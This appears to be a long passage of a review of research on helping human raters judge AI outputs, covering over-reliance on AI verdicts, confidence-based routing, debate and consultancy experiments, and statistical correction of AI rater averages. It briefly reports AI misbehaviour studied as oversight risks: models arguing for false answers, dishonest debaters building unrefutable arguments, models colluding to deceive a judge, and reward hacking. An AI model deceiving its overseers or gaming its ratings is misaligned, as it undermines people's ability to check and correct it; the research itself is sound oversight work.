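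Showing only the evidence raised accuracy by 8 points when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The fuller display raised accuracy by almost 15 points when the assistant was right, the largest gain of any form of help. But it lowered accuracy by about 16 points when the assistant was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Adding the confidence score changed little.

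The harm occurred even though the display warned raters in several places that it could be misleading and labelled each verdict as a prediction that might be incorrect. Showing an overall verdict with a confidence score, but no evidence or reasoning, also made raters significantly less accurate on sentences the assistant got wrong. Showing only a verdict, or reasoning without any verdicts, lowered their accuracy on those sentences too, but these drops could have been due to chance.

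Showing search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%). Showing two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts made little difference either (64.9%). This was a weak test of showing opposing arguments, because the display had twice as much text as any other and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue a given side.

The advantage of showing evidence is uncertain. If evidence did nothing, an improvement this large over no help would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But there were nine displays to compare with the unassisted group, and the chance that at least one would do this well or this badly by luck could be as high as one in five. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays. The over-reliance caused by showing reasoning with verdicts is much better supported, since a result like it would arise by chance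 less than one time in a thousand if that display had no effect.

Evidence helps raters even when the assistant's verdict is wrong, probably because the assistant often found the right page and then misread it. A rater who reads the quotation without the assistant's interpretation can still get the answer right. So "wrong" in the table describes the assistant's final verdict, not everything the rater saw.

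The term under-reliance also needs care. Jain and colleagues count every error a rater makes when the assistant is right as under-reliance, and the rate was still 14% with the fullest display. But raters in the evidence group never saw a verdict they could reject. Their 21% includes cases where they misjudged good evidence or where the evidence was too thin to settle the matter. The measure therefore captures how much of the assistant's knowledge reached the final rating.

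The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled a rater's hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy. No group's overall accuracy rose significantly, and raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Unassisted raters did become more accurate on the sentences that the assistant got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), which suggests that they were trying harder. Every form of help made raters slower, and search results slowed them the most.

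### When a verdict is the better choice

The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose that it is right on a share *p* of sentences, and that the effects in the table stay the same size. Compared with no help, the two displays then change raters' accuracy by

evidence: 8.0 × p + 2.5 × (1 − p)

reasoning and verdicts: 14.7 × p − 16.5 × (1 − p)

On the 280 uncertain sentences, where *p* is 0.605, evidence gains about 6 points and the fuller display about 2. If these effects held at higher values of *p*, the fuller display would overtake evidence at roughly 0.74 and would look clearly better on the complete set, where the assistant is right 87.7% of the time. The effects surely change somewhat, but Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays beat evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

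Verdicts make raters look accurate on easy sentences, but once routing is in place, those sentences no longer go to people. A developer that tested displays on a random sample of sentences could therefore choose the display that does worst on the sentences that still need people.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar trade-off with a different task and model. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong but plausible. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

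| Rater sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The acceptance rates in the table were calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance figures that Irons and colleagues report. People who read explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who read paragraphs. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the groups, might miss this and choose explanations because they are fastest. By the same calculation as before, explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than paragraphs once about 74% of the answers were right. This matches the figure from Jain and colleagues' data,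 probably by coincidence.

People who saw the retrieved paragraphs made the opposite mistake, rejecting about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, although their lead over the paragraph group could have been due to chance.

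This experiment put explanations at a greater disadvantage than the one at Google DeepMind. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that a second AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but much of the time it argued for a false one. The 60% figure therefore reflects what a one-sided assistant can do more than what an honest one usually does.

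*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that explanations made people rely more on wrong AI verdicts. Its 208 participants each looked at eight claims, with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two source documents they could click to open. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest no explanation. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Participants used wrong verdicts 39% of the time when the verdict was explained, 32% when the uncertainty was explained and 36% when there was no explanation, differences small enough to be chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand.

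That doesn't fit easily with the Google DeepMind results, where raters had the evidence in front of them and still followed wrong verdicts. But the two studies made different comparisons. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' study saw a verdict, so the study shows only that adding an explanation did little to increase the verdict's influence. It also had no group without evidence, so it is hard to say what the evidence prevented. And because the researchers asked participants to decide whether the AI was good enough to use, they may have been more suspicious than raters who just want to get a sentence labeled.

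Their records of which evidence people opened may be more informative. Only three of the 208 participants opened none, but those without an explanation opened all of it 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who had one. An explanation seems to replace some of the reading, even where it does no visible harm.

### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues ran a third wave with the same pool of raters, who by then had done a lot of fact-checking for this and other projects. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

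Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters' accuracy. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked. AI ratings combined with unassisted majority votes were right 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% when raters saw evidence and 88.9% when they saw the full display.

The simplest explanation is that raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the assistant's searches didn't help them, but its verdicts could still mislead them. However, the researchers did not follow each person over time, and better raters may have been more likely to stay in the pool. Participants could also take part in several conditions, so someone in the unassisted condition might already have learned from the assistant, as may have happened with the climate raters who had seen critiques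 in earlier studies. In that case, the comparison understates the assistant's benefit.

This makes the 91.3% harder to interpret. It came from an extra round between the second and third waves. The researchers needed enough votes per sentence, so they opened that round to everyone who had taken part before. They compared the result with the 89.3% raters achieved without help in the first wave. Some of the two-point difference must reflect practice, since practised raters later reached 90.3% without help, even with fewer votes per sentence, which normally makes a majority less accurate. The second wave is better evidence that the display itself made a difference to less practised raters, because separate groups worked at the same time.

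For a developer with permanent staff, the third wave is probably the more relevant result. It also suggests that a single trial of an assistant soon goes out of date, because the assistant, the raters and the model whose answers they check all change.

### Why people with advice usually do worse than the AI

The Google DeepMind result is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, offers a reason why routing might help.

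The effect of combining people with AI depended most on which was better at the task alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did better when people were stronger (a standardised effect of 0.46) and worse when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One research group ran the same experiment on different tasks and got both results. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%.

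Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, but someone who can't recognise a fake review can't tell when the AI's verdict on one is wrong.

Rating the accuracy of every sentence resembles the hotel-review task, because the AI is better at it than people are. Confidence-based routing selects sentences that people judge better than the AI, as in the bird task. Jain and colleagues' data fit this account. When raters judged every sentence, they did not beat the AI even with help, but on the 280 uncertain sentences, people with or without help did better than the AI.

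The 2024 analysis also found that showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, although much of the research had focused on these features. Most of these experiments predate current chatbots, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong, but the overall pattern is almost the same even though nearly all the studies are new.

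In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This can be consistent with the findings on over-reliance, because following an AI that is usually right raises people's average performance. When the comparison was with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the update found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Workers recruited online benefited less from AI than other participants, and most of the studies in this section recruited their participants online. The analysis can't show that any of these features caused the differences.

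### The same idea with newer models

Two follow-ups have tried routing and assistance with newer models and a wider range of tasks. Neither repeated the comparison between showing evidence and showing a verdict, so the main finding about displays still comes from one assistant built on an older model.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. It helped so little partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and partly because the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Under the best routing rules, the model's answer was kept in at least 93% of cases.

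They also tried having the model split each question into parts, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to a person. On the questions where the model was least sure, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points for factual questions that needed a web search and by 25 points for questions about long texts, though these subsets were small. It did not help with deception. Given a conversation in which an assistant might be misbehaving while giving gardening advice, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously.

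*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the larger follow-up, with 3,957 questions on subjects such as factual accuracy, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. It used 416 raters and models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini families. To measure what people could add, it sorts every question into one of four groups, shown here for Sonnet and the majority vote of three unassisted raters. The figures for "both right" and "both wrong" are calculated from the other two.

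| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because switching from the model's answer to the people's would correct an error on those questions. They call the 15.5% the risk, because the same switch would introduce an error. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever the model or the people had it, and would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. A router improves on the model alone only if it sends people more questions from the opportunity than from the risk.

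The opportunity was larger than in Xu and colleagues' study, partly because the researchers chose tasks that are difficult for models. People also added more than a second model would have. Their errors overlapped less with either model's errors than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other, and a perfect router choosing between the two models would have reached only 74.9%.

But help from a model removed much of the opportunity. In one condition, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This reduces the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7% of all questions and the best possible score from 78.0% to about 72%. With Gemini and a version of the divided-work method, accuracy on questions that the model got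 wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though overall accuracy rose slightly.

Listing several answers was meant to help people notice when the first one was wrong, but it mostly didn't. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The work was also divided unevenly. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, so people mainly reviewed its work.

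These comparisons are weaker than those at Google DeepMind. The researchers can't show that they assigned raters to conditions at random, and the assistants couldn't search the web, although the models answering alone could on two of the factual datasets. The lack of web search probably explains some of the damage, including a fall of 26 points on questions that call for a search, but it can't easily explain all of it. Raters were told not to use outside help when judging detailed plans for unsafe actions by a robot or other agent, yet the share they judged correctly still fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list of answers.

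Shi and colleagues also report two mistakes that nearly reversed their results. At first, the unassisted condition had more than twice as many votes per question on one dataset, which made its majority votes look better than they should. On another dataset, the software discarded a quarter of the unassisted ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format, which the assisted display prevented. The second error alone accounted for most of the apparent benefit of one form of help on that dataset. Other studies of rater assistance could easily contain similar errors.

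Routing did no better than assistance. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. The models' stated confidence was somewhat informative, but not enough to identify the questions on which people would do better. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time.

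The success at Google DeepMind therefore seems to depend on conditions that don't hold everywhere. Its confidence measure worked well, and its raters could look up the answer. Checking one sentence at a time also helped, because an ordinary person can check a claim like "strawberries contain vitamin C" in a few minutes. Raters usually have to judge whole answers, which can also mislead by leaving something out, and checking single sentences won't catch that.

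### Rating before seeing the advice

If AI advice keeps raters from noticing what they would have noticed on their own, one remedy is to collect their judgment first. This is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing. The rater commits to an answer, then sees the AI's, and may revise. Warren and colleagues list it among the common remedies for over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues propose testing it next, together with evidence-only displays.

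Having raters answer before they see the assistant's verdict also helps the developer, who keeps the first answer and so has an independent judgment even if the rater then gives in to a wrong verdict. A router can use either answer. The experts in *EduPanel* worked in this order, and they seldom changed their ratings after seeing an AI rater's planted errors. But that study had no group that saw the AI's judgment first, so it can't show that the order made the difference.

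Having raters answer before they see the AI's help takes longer, because every rater has to do the whole task unaided first. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice, which would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. On sentences that the AI gets right, the fullest display raised accuracy by almost 15 points, and this order would probably reduce that gain. The size of the reduction is unknown, because neither the Google DeepMind study nor its two follow-ups tested this order.

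## Questioning an assistant or hearing two sides

Critiques and fact-checks give every rater the same help, whatever that rater is unsure about. A rater who can talk to the assistant can ask for a definition, question a step or request a quotation before deciding. In another method, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater acts as judge. Researchers hope that both methods will work even when the rater knows much less than the models. In most of the experiments, people pick the right answer to a question, as a stand-in for rating a model's answer.

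### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an influential early test at Anthropic. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, with four options per question. One set came from practice exams for students and professionals. The other was about stories of some 5,000 words, and people had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The assistant was an early Anthropic chatbot that often made mistakes. People could ask it anything, and could reset the conversation to check whether it would give the same answer.

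| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People who questioned the model scored about 10 points higher than the model at its best, and 18 to 28 points higher than people working without it. On the exam questions, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset between questions, and looked for inconsistencies in the answers. On the stories, they asked for quotations and checked that they appeared in the text.

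These results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did very well alone (84% and 89%). That makes sense in a study of people who know less than the model, but it also removes the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which raters normally don't, although their accuracy hardly improved during the study. They also trusted the results too much. On the exam questions where the group voted with the most confidence, 19% of its answers were wrong.

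### What people knew and the model didn't

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the conversations from this experiment. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they asked nothing. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

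Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and adopting the model's answer for the rest. People who do this can score higher than the model did, and higher than they would alone, without ever catching a mistake in the model's reasoning.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. People alone got 57.2% of the exam questions right. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, with a one-in-four chance each time, they knew about 43%. Suppose they then adopted the model's answer on the other 57%, and it was right at its usual rate:

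43% + 57% × 57.2% = 76%

This is almost exactly the 75.4% that people scored with the model. The match is partly luck, since knowledge doesn't divide so neatly and the model was probably less accurate on the questions people didn't know. But it shows that people could have achieved the exam results without any skill at questioning.

They don't rule out that asking helped, either. People naturally ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if asking helped. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern for the stories, where people could not have known the answers beforehand. The same calculation gives 72% for the stories, somewhat below the actual 76.8%. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but checking quotations against the text may well have helped.

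The explanation matters because an advantage based on people's own knowledge shrinks as models improve. Under this strategy,

gain over the model = share of questions people know × model's error rate on those questions

In the example, the gain is 43% × 42.8%, or 18 points. If the model gets only 5% of those questions wrong, the gain is 2 points. If the model can correctly answer every question its raters can, the raters add nothing, and they lower the score whenever they are confident but wrong. People can still contribute on tasks that are difficult for models, such as those Shi and colleagues chose.

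### When people have little knowledge to add

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answer was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online questioned GPT-3.5, using tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers. Before any help, people were right 55% of the time. After questioning the model, they were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had read the two arguments. They would have scored 75% by always adopting the model's answer, and only the 69% is significantly lower than that.

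The extended version of the paper (2025) examines how people reached the right answer despite the model's mistakes. Each person had one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. People answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, or 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in what the model said, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

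People who read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. This analysis was not planned, but the result is a point in favour of hearing two sides.

The second experiment gave people a much better chance to check. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks for $17.50 per question. They told the freelancers that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question, a participant went through three steps:

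1. Give a probability for each answer without help.
2. Read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then revise the probabilities.
3. Research the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and give a final judgment.

Half of the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

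On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching the question, even when the answer was wrong. Many took the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant, who found a legal question hard to understand, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another found several rules that seemed to support GPT-4's wrong answer and nothing to support the alternative, and grew more confident. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes.

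Some of this behaviour is sensible. A person who knows nothing about surgery is right to follow an adviser who is correct three times out of four. People also moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so to some extent they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Only ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, too few to show how much of the confidence came from seeing it first.

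But finding no contradiction is weak evidence that the AI is right if the search would probably have found none even if the AI were wrong. Suppose a non-expert finds no contradiction in 90% of cases where the AI is right and 80% of cases where it is wrong. If they were 75% confident in the AI's answer before searching, finding no contradiction should raise their confidence only to 77%.

Current models would get many more of these questions right, so people who followed their answers would score higher. But the remaining mistakes would be no easier to catch, and people would have better reason to assume there were none.

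### Two models argue and a person judges

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives an opposing model the job of finding contradictions. Two equally capable models each receive a different answer to defend. They write their arguments, read each other's and reply, usually for a few rounds, and then a judge picks an answer. Debate should favour the truth if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

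In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from the same collection of stories that Bowman and colleagues had used. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

For comparison, other judges heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, a setup researchers call consultancy. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the single adviser. When GPT-4 played these roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did, often repeated quotations, and rarely addressed its opponent's points.

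Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved model debates by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges who had not read the story were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% without help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference, which is surprising because questions should help a judge resolve whatever is still unclear.

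In some earlier debate experiments, judges answered questions about a science-fiction story and had no reason to care which answer was true. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited 68 people with settled views on COVID-19, half of whom doubted the scientific mainstream. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When judges started with the right answer and the single adviser argued against it, only 49% of them kept it. When Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change, debate's lead over the single adviser ranged from 4 to 10 points.

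The most recent of these experiments has the strongest debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it no special documents. Judges chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not rise with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

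The judges in the debate group had started below chance, so part of their improvement may have been regression to the mean. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a smaller but more believable gain. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

| Experiment | What debaters had that judges lacked | Judges without help | Single adviser | Debate |
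|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge from training | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

In the last two rows, the figure without help is the debate group's score before the debate. Debate leads by about 10 points in every row but one. In the last row, the lead could be due to chance, because the two groups had only about 90 and 80 people.

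In all of these experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude knew more about the topics than the judges did, which shows that the information need not be a hidden document.

Debate has a much poorer record when the judge already has the information. Most of this evidence comes from models acting as judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Three small open models also got worse.

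*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied code and logic problems where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A post on the same experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the later replies changed almost nothing, so a single critique may do as well as a debate on such problems.

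### Judging a dispute one could not settle alone

The argument for debate resembles the argument for juries. Jurors who could not have investigated a fraud themselves may still see which side's story fits the documents. Giving raters critiques already relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A debate also shows them whether the other side has a good reply.

For this to work, the dispute has to depend on something the judge can check. Genuine quotations provided this in the story experiments. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. In medicine or law, even genuine quotations may not be enough, because a non-expert may not understand what they imply. Google DeepMind's raters got no clear benefit from seeing two opposing fact-checks, though the two sides could not answer each other.

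The side with the right answer also has to find and use the decisive evidence. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Better debaters should make this mistake less often, but they will also be better at defending wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues tested which effect is stronger by making their debaters more persuasive. This made the judges, which were language models, more accurate, whereas making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate in training, with a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that such training makes models less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring than standard training on AI ratings does.

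These encouraging results may not hold for every kind of dispute. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and technical that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Michael and colleagues accept that some debates may become too complex to judge, and hope that judges will then at least report that they are unsure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced models will cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other.

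Judges also make avoidable mistakes. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Training would probably reduce both kinds of mistake.

A more basic problem is the comparison with a single adviser who is wrong half of the time. A developer's model is usually right much more often than that. Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. Their judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when the adviser argued against it. If the adviser tells the truth in a share *p* of cases, and judges react in the same way, their accuracy is

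84% × p + 37% × (1 − p)

This equals debate's 70.1% when *p* is about 0.7. With a more reliable adviser, judges would have done better on average without the debate.

The other experiments also look less impressive when compared with the models' own answers. In Khan and colleagues' study, a language model that could read the stories was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% for people judging debates. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 alone was right on 84.9% of the questions, compared with 57.6% for people using debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method beat open consultancy, where a leading model argues for its own answer and a person then decides.

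The main purpose of debate, however, is to catch cases where the model is wrong or dishonest, which is where a single adviser performs worst, rather than to raise average accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, replacing the adviser with a debate would lower accuracy by about 14 points when the adviser is right and raise it by about 33 points when the adviser is wrong. That is worthwhile if an unnoticed error does much more harm than a wrongly rejected answer.

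The 33 points are probably too optimistic. The researchers told the adviser which side to argue, so it often argued against a correct answer that the model could have given. When a model gives a wrong answer without being told to, it may be unable to produce the right one, and the copy assigned to defend the right answer then has less relevant information to draw on. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment is one of the few to test people on such questions. Reading arguments for both answers helped them, but it did not make them more accurate overall than the model.

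## Estimating quality from a few human ratings and many AI ratings

Critiques, evidence and debate are meant to make individual ratings more accurate. Often, though, a developer only needs to know how good a model is overall, such as what share of its answers are acceptable. An AI rater can grade every output cheaply, but its average may be too high or too low. If people also rate a small random sample of the same outputs, the developer can estimate the AI rater's average error and subtract it from the AI rater's overall average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It doesn't correct individual ratings, but it can produce a sound average even when the AI rater is often wrong.

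### Why the AI rater's average is not enough

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) graded ten leading models on multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the resulting ranking of the models was very different from the correct one.

For example, suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 two-choice questions right. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 plus 10 more. Marked against the judge's answers, X scores 95 and Y, the better model, scores 90, because every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

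High agreement with gold labels doesn't rule this out. An AI rater that agrees with them 95% of the time can still put a model's score 5 points too high or too low, and the error can differ from model to model. To guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both.

### The correction

Suppose the AI rater alone grades *N* outputs, and both people and the AI rater grade another *n*, chosen at random. The estimate of the model's quality is

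average AI rating on the *N* outputs + average of (human rating − AI rating) on the *n* outputs

In another invented example, the AI rater accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People and the AI rater then both grade 200 more:

| | AI rater accepts | AI rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People accept** | 136 | 4 | 140 |
| **People reject** | 20 | 40 | 60 |

People accept 70% of the 200 sampled outputs and the AI rater accepts 78%, so the correction is −8 points and the estimate is 72%. Because the sample is random, the correction will on average cancel the AI rater's error over all outputs, however large that error is.

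The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change from one sample to another, is

Var(*A*)/*N* + Var(*H* − *A*)/*n*

Here *A* is the AI rating of an output, *H* is the human rating, and Var is the variance across outputs. With 10,000 AI ratings the first term is close to zero, so precision depends on how consistent the AI rater's errors are. If it overrated every output by the same amount, a single human rating would be enough to correct it. In the example, the 95% margin of error is ±6.4 points with the human ratings alone and ±4.7 points with the correction. The AI rater's own average has a margin of only ±0.8 points, but that average is probably far too high.

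A poor AI rater can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human ratings alone, because subtracting its ratings adds noise. If *H* and *A* have the same variance, the correction helps only when their correlation, *ρ*, is above 0.5. The solution is to give the AI ratings a weight, *w*:

average *H* on the *n* outputs + *w* × (average *A* on the *N* outputs − average *A* on the *n* outputs)

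A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI rater. The best weight is Cov(*H*, *A*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*A*)), where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two ratings rise and fall together. With that weight, the variance becomes

Var(*H*)/*n* × (1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*))

When *N* is very large, *n* human ratings combined with the AI ratings are as informative as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) human ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.7, 200 human ratings are as informative as 200/0.51, or about 390. With only 2,000 AI ratings, the equivalent number falls to about 360.

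The correlation in the example is 0.71. The best weight is 0.77, which gives an estimate of 71.5% with a margin of ±4.5 points. The AI rater agreed with people on 88% of the sample, but its 10,000 ratings added only as much information as about 190 more human ratings.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method by estimating the gap in quality between pairs of machine translation systems. People had already rated all the translations, so the true gap was known. When the estimates relied on one AI rater alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

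The savings can be small, though. For a comparison of two systems, the relevant correlation is between the human and AI ratings of the *difference* between two translations of the same sentence. Across all the automatic metrics that Gao and colleagues examined, good and bad, this correlation averaged between 0.17 and 0.25, depending on the data. With a correlation of 0.25, about 6% fewer human ratings are needed. They also warn that the usual significance test can give too many false positives when the human sample is small, because the weight and the variance are estimated from the same few ratings.

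### When the human sample misleads

The correction fails if people don't rate a random sample. Suppose the AI rater in the example overestimates quality by 20 points on the quarter of answers where its confidence is lowest and by 4 points on the rest, an average of 8. If people rate only that quarter, the developer will subtract 20 points and report 60% instead of 72%.

Routing by confidence can't supply the sample by itself, because every output needs some chance of selection and routing sends people only the outputs the AI is unsure about. A developer can sample some kinds of output more heavily than others, provided it knows each output's chance of selection and weights the ratings to compensate.

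A sample can also be random but come from the wrong population. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers cases where the raters or outputs available during testing differ from those after release. Its method combines a model that predicts human ratings with another that reweights the sample, and the result is valid if either is good enough. A new version of the judged model is also a new population. The AI rater may rate one version too high and the next too low, so the developer needs new human ratings for each.

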